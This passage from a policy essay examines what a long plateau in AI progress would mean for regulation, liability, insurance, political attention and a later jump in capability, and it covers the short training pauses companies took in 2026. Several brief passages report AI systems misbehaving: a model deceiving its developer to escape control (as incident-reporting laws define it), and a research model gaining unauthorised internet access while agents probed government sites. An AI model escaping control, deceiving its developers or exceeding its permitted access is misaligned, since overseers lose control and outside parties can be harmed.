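| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks AI agents can manage would grow 32-fold in that time. If AI stopped improving, the models on sale when the rules took effect would be no more capable than the ones legislators had in mind when they voted. If the cause were technical, the power to limit capability growth would have no use, but the tests and safety standards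 would still be useful.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. By contrast, legislators in several states had put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Without new laws, courts have to settle liability case by case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The customer had used the chatbot in November 2022, so even this small claim took 15 months, and other courts do not have to follow the decision. A case about an agent that caused serious losses could take years longer if appealed, but during a plateau companies would still be using similar agents when the final ruling came. Legislation on liability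 can be just as slow. New European product liability rules that cover software are due to apply from 9 December 2026, more than four years after the European Commission proposed them.

### Reporting accidents

Regulators, courts and insurers need records of what goes wrong. California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. The state definitions generally require actual harm, such as an injury. The draft's definition does not, but it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control, which the state laws include. The original FRONTIER Act also called for prompt reports of serious incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to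 set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

These measures all focus on frontier developers and catastrophic risks. None of them would require a small firm to report that its bookkeeping agent had paid a thief. Regulators would need a separate system to count such errors, perhaps run by the authorities that already supervise banks, hospitals and other industries.

### How boilers became insurable

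Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, and engineers disagreed about why. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. The following year, a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which combined insurance with regular inspection. From 1867 it published a magazine with its inspectors' findings and lists of explosions.

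Insurance gave owners a reason to accept inspection, and inspection reduced the number of claims. Each visit also added to the insurer's records. If boilers with a certain kind of corrosion exploded more often, the insurer could charge their owners more or insist on repairs. Inspectors found far more defects than there were explosions, so they could learn about dangerous boilers before anyone was hurt.

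Governments and engineers were slow to turn this experience into rules. Britain began requiring owners to report most boiler explosions in 1882. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and two years later the state set up a board to write detailed boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' first boiler code dates from 1914, 48 years after the Hartford company began.

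Builders moved to higher boiler pressures during those years, so insurers can cover a technology that is still changing. But an individual boiler changed only through wear after an inspector approved it, while a company's AI agent may be running on a different model within months.

Actuaries have a standard rule for how far to trust a loss record. To be 90% sure that the claim rate it has observed is within 5% of the true rate, an insurer needs (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. With fewer, it combines the record with its original guess:

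**estimated claim rate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × original guess**

Z, the weight given to the claims record, is √(number of claims / 1,082). Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms that use AI agents. It guesses that 3% of them will make a claim each year, but only 1% do, and the average claim is $200,000. The last column below leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Time with the same AI | Claims | Weight on the record | Yearly price per firm |
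|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | $6,000 |
| 90 days | 25 | 15% | $5,400 |
| 1 year | 100 | 30% | $4,800 |
| 3 years | 300 | 53% | $3,900 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 96% | $2,200 |

The true cost of insuring each firm is $2,000. If a new model arrived every 90 days and the insurer had to start its record again each time, it would never charge less than about $5,400. Many careful firms would refuse to pay that much, leaving the insurer with riskier customers.

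### Insurers are excluding AI

In 2026 insurers have little experience of AI losses, and many are declining to cover them. In January the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and some other claims against a business. It defines generative AI to include any machine-based system trained on data that can create content or responses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The law firm Jones Day (2026) warns policyholders to expect many insurers to use the wording because they rely heavily on ISO's forms. The insurer Berkley has its own exclusion, which it labels "absolute".

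Insurers had still not settled on an approach by the summer, when Insurance Journal (2026) reported that nobody yet knew how broad their exclusions would be. According to a September report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), most policies did not mention AI, so businesses and insurers could end up arguing over who should pay.

Erin Kenneally, an insurance specialist, believes insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that many companies have lost cover without knowing (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). That view suits Kenneally, whose company aims to supply the evidence insurers need to price AI risks. But Fenwick, a law firm, also finds that insurers exclude AI more often than they explicitly cover it.

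Some new cover resembles boiler insurance. A start-up called Harbor plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and insure the risk that remains, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). During a plateau, a company like Harbor could learn which limits on agents prevent losses and charge less to customers that adopt them.

Boilers usually explode one at a time, but one flaw in a shared model could hit all 10,000 firms in the example. Their claims would then total $2 billion, while premiums of $6,000 each would bring in only $60 million a year. Shared flaws would also make a long claims record less informative. If 1,000 claims came from only ten separate flaws, the insurer would have evidence from about ten events, which would justify giving the record a weight of roughly 10% instead of 96%. Waiting for more data would help only slowly. Governments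 might have to share the largest losses, as the American government agreed to do for terrorism in 2002, after insurers had begun to exclude it from coverage.

### Why attention might fade

In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (2024), the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that a plateau would be bad for safety rules. He expects politicians to relax if they see few new capabilities. People who had warned of fast-growing dangers would seem to have raised a false alarm, and politicians might distrust their later warnings. Companies would press for looser rules, arguing that these would help AI start improving again.

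Leicht makes this argument without testing it, but something similar happened on a small scale in August 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5, many users were disappointed, and commentators asked whether AI was stalling. Within days David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong. This is weak evidence that disappointment changed policy, because the push against regulation had begun earlier. In June, senators were trying to tie broadband money to a ten-year halt on state AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, and the Senate rejected the halt by 99 votes to 1 in July. California's governor still signed the state's incident-reporting law about seven weeks after GPT-5 came out.

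Political interest can also fade while AI is improving. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recalls when OpenAI called for licensing and governments gathered for an AI safety summit. The American government later opposed state rules, and international meetings turned towards investment and adoption. A jump in capability then helped reverse the mood in Washington. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. A plateau would bring no such jumps, which makes Leicht's worry more plausible.

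Earlier AI slumps offer mixed evidence. A critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to deep cuts in British AI research, and a boom in rule-based "expert systems" collapsed in the late 1980s. Governments then had hardly any AI rules to weaken, so these episodes mostly show that funding can disappear. But in January 1978, during the first slump, France passed a law restricting decisions about people based only on automated processing. The law followed a public outcry over a plan to link government databases. People wanted protection from computers officials already had, even though AI research was doing badly.

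An investment slump would also leave less money for safety research. A developer that spent 5% of a $10 billion budget on safety would spend $500 million. If the budget fell by 60%, the same share would be $200 million, and managers might cut the share as well. During layoffs in 2023, Microsoft closed an AI product ethics team, though it kept other staff with related duties. Companies would probably protect research that makes their products more reliable, because customers pay for reliability. Research on rare catastrophes would depend more on governments and charities.

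Established users could become another obstacle. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued that governments can easily change a new technology but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. A plateau would give regulators time to learn what harm AI does, but businesses could become dependent on it in the meantime. A rule that a person must approve every large payment by an AI agent would cost most firms little in 2026. Ten years later, many might no longer have staff who could do this, which would give them a reason to lobby against the rule.

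### Would accidents bring attention back?

Victims of accidents can also lobby. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in a letter to the Senate that the summer's accidents involving groups of AI agents, and whistleblowers' accounts, required binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). In the same week, two senators from opposing parties pressed for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

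People found these accidents alarming partly because they expected AI to become more capable. The same accidents in the eighth year of a plateau might cause less alarm, because they would be weaker evidence about the future. They would still be a reason to deal with the harm AI was already doing. The Brockton explosion and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggest that one conspicuous failure can be enough to produce a law.

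Attention is much less likely to return for harms that build up slowly or have not happened yet. A profession can lose its skills over twenty years without any one event that makes the news. Funding to prepare for a rare catastrophe is hard to defend when nobody has been hurt, so ten years without one could weaken that preparation even if the danger stayed the same.

Insurers could help keep up the pressure for AI safety rules if they had money at stake. In 1981 the American government cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, a large car insurer, challenged the decision in court, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not properly justified it. An insurer that excludes AI losses from its policies has much less reason to fight for AI safety rules.

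Leicht proposes that governments build regulators with the expertise, access and tools to follow AI through both fast and slow periods. He also advises AI safety campaigners to acknowledge that progress might stall, so that a plateau would not discredit them. A regulator with permanent staff and steady fee income could keep collecting accident reports when few politicians were interested, and could have a draft rule ready when an accident renewed their interest.

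## What would happen if progress resumed after a long pause?

During a long plateau, chips could get cheaper, researchers could collect ideas that nobody had tried at full scale, and businesses could connect AI to more of their work. Unused resources or readiness of this kind, called an overhang, make later change faster, so the plateau could end in a jump.

### Cheaper chips and untried ideas

If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubles five times in a decade, so a developer that resumed training after a ten-year plateau could buy 32 times as much computing for the same money. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated the doubling time for machine-learning chips at about 2.1 years, which would give 27 times as much.

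| Doubling time | Computing per dollar after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 102 times as much |
| 2 years | 32 times |
| 3 years | 10 times |
| 5 years | 4 times |

Epoch AI also estimates that developers increased the computing power used in their largest training runs four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024, largely by buying more chips. At that pace, a 32-fold increase took between two and two and a half years. Cheaper chips alone might therefore allow about two years' worth of that growth in the months that one training run takes.

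Better training methods would add to this. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months for only the first two years of a halt, developers would need an eighth as much. Combined with the gain above, a dollar would go 256 times as far as before. But researchers often can't tell whether an idea works at large scale without trying it, which a strict halt would forbid, so some of the ideas saved up during the halt would fail.

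Chip progress could also slow. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 survey by Jeffrey Heninger, points out that AI companies are among the main buyers of graphics chips and the only buyers of some specialised ones. If a halt cut their demand, chipmakers would have less reason to improve those chips. The effect would be weaker in a plateau where use kept growing, because companies would still need chips to run existing models. It would be stronger if investors had abandoned AI.

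### A new model in established jobs

When ChatGPT came out in 2022, few people depended on chatbots or gave them valuable data. Leicht argues that their early faults therefore had little practical effect. After a plateau, businesses would already have connected AI to their software, given it permissions and become used to trusting it. A company could put a new model in charge of its payments on the day the model was released, perhaps with few staff left who could take over if it failed.

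Suppose a new model has a fault that causes one harmful failure in every 100,000 tasks, and its developer needs three weeks to find and repair it. If 100 firms try the model on 1,000 tasks a day each, they will see about 21 failures before the repair. If 10,000 firms switch to it at once, they will see about 2,100.

Some firms would switch more slowly. An agent built around the old model might break with the new one, and a careful firm would not want to replace a system that has a ten-year record with one that has none. But competitors that switched early could pressure the others to follow.

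Lessons from the plateau might also be less useful than expected. Leicht notes that new kinds of AI can bring new kinds of risk. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, produces decisions that are much harder to explain than those of simpler programs. But some earlier fears about machines that single-mindedly pursue one goal have so far fitted deep learning poorly. If the next advance came from a different method, monitors and safety training designed for the old models might not work on the new ones.

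### Why the cause of the plateau matters

How quickly AI could start improving again would depend on why it had stopped.

| Cause of the plateau | What might be ready when it ended | What the next advance would need |
|---|---|---|
| Technical stall | Cheaper chips and experienced users | A new idea |
| Loss of investment | Ideas that nobody could afford to try | Money and staff |
| Legal halt on training | Cheaper chips and untested ideas | Permission and a few months of training |
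| Limit on release | Better models already in use inside companies | Permission |

After a legal halt, developers might already know what to do next, such as training a larger model with the old method. Everyone would know the date they could start, so governments could prepare.

A limit on release could end even more abruptly for customers. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI can manage grows about tenfold a year. If governments lifted such a limit after one year, customers could move to models that manage tasks ten times as long without having used any in between.

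A technical stall would end only when somebody had the right idea, which could happen in any year or never. Progress could then jump. AI Impacts describes how the capacity of optical cables stopped growing for a time because the next design needed three changes to work together. Once engineers had made all three, capacity quickly caught up with its earlier trend. In AI, whoever found the new idea could immediately use it with chips that had been getting cheaper for ten years, possibly after governments had stopped paying attention.

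### Have other technologies jumped after a pause?

Critics of pausing AI fear that capabilities would jump afterwards, leaving people less time to adapt to each new level than steady progress would. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a war, a ban or some other outside force had held a technology back while an important input kept improving, and where the technology then quickly returned to its old trend. It found no good example.

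The land speed record came closest to catching up with its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after progress resumed, but did not quite reach the old trend.

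AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and scientists replaced it the next year with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and the skilled people take longer to return than the investors.

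The survey is less reassuring than it first appears. Many of its graphs show pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but AI Impacts describes only a few in which an outside force caused the pause. AI may also be more like the racing car than like most technologies. Developers have repeatedly made models more capable by using more computing power, so they could probably turn cheaper chips into better models quickly. A permanent ban would prevent a jump, but it would also forgo the benefits of better AI. AI Impacts considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause. That seems fair for a legal halt if governments kept some limits in place afterwards.

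### Is the time worth the wait?

Supporters of a pause argue that people need the time even if AI later catches up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that people will need many years of slower development to learn how to safely build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement, especially with China. The researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until security and alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

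Others want AI to develop more slowly without stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They want to be able to slow AI development if more time is needed, which is a smaller request than an immediate pause.

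Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate how long a delay is worth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. They have an average of about 40 years left, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing and disease. If people had to choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would give them longer lives on average as long as:

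**(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 years > 40 years**

This holds for any risk below about 97%. When people can also wait, safety research reduces the risk each year, but some people die before they can benefit. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best wait is less than ten years. Bostrom would place the wait after developers have built the powerful system but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then study the system itself. A ten-year plateau at the late-2026 level would come too early for researchers to do that.

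One of Bostrom's simplifications makes long waits look worse than they are. His basic model has one person in 40 dying each year, or about 22% over ten years. If the initial risk were 20%, a ten-year wait would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. But Bostrom also puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, about 8% of people would die during the wait, and it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to below about 13%. The posted version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also explicitly leaves out the goal of minimising existential risk. Giving weight to future generations would justify longer waits, since they would never live if people died out.

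Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered more. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military. In an extreme case, a halt could last so long that dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, and governments could no longer control who trained or used them.

### The short pauses of 2026

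OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026. In August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to the Chinese report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), OpenAI then resumed some of this work but kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI still expected to release its next models soon, and the pause affected later ones.

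In late September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause ended on 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company expected to have to pause again as AI developed. During the second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

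On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For the first 14 days after training each new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable.

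Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company gives up in such a pause. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Some readers in China had similar doubts about OpenAI in August and suggested that a safety pause could hide a training run that had gone badly.

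The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when pretraining starts, which creates a very small overhang.

The group's model suggests that waiting periods would do more. Amodei proposes a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. Researchers would lose little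 by using the previous model, because it would be only slightly worse. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These cases show that a developer can stop a major training run and start again later. The estimates also suggest that a ten-year halt would have to cover much more than the largest runs, because developers could still make progress through smaller experiments.

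The pauses provide almost no evidence about how a ten-year halt would end. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it rises by about 4% in six weeks. The pauses were too short for users to build a decade of work around one model, or to give investors and researchers much reason to leave the field. They also did not test whether rival companies and countries would obey a common halt, because each company acted alone.

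### Restarting in steps

A government that had halted training could let it resume gradually. For example, it could first limit training runs to the computing power developers used before the halt, then double the limit every six months. The limit would take two and a half years to rise 32-fold, and testers could study each new generation of models before the next arrived. The government would also have to test the models themselves, because better methods could still produce a jump in capability within the limit. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, even without a halt.

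After a technical stall, there might be no such limit in place when somebody found the idea that restarted progress. Businesses could still introduce the new models slowly. A firm could let a new model read invoices and suggest payments while the old model or a person kept making the payments, then give the new model more authority as its own record grew.
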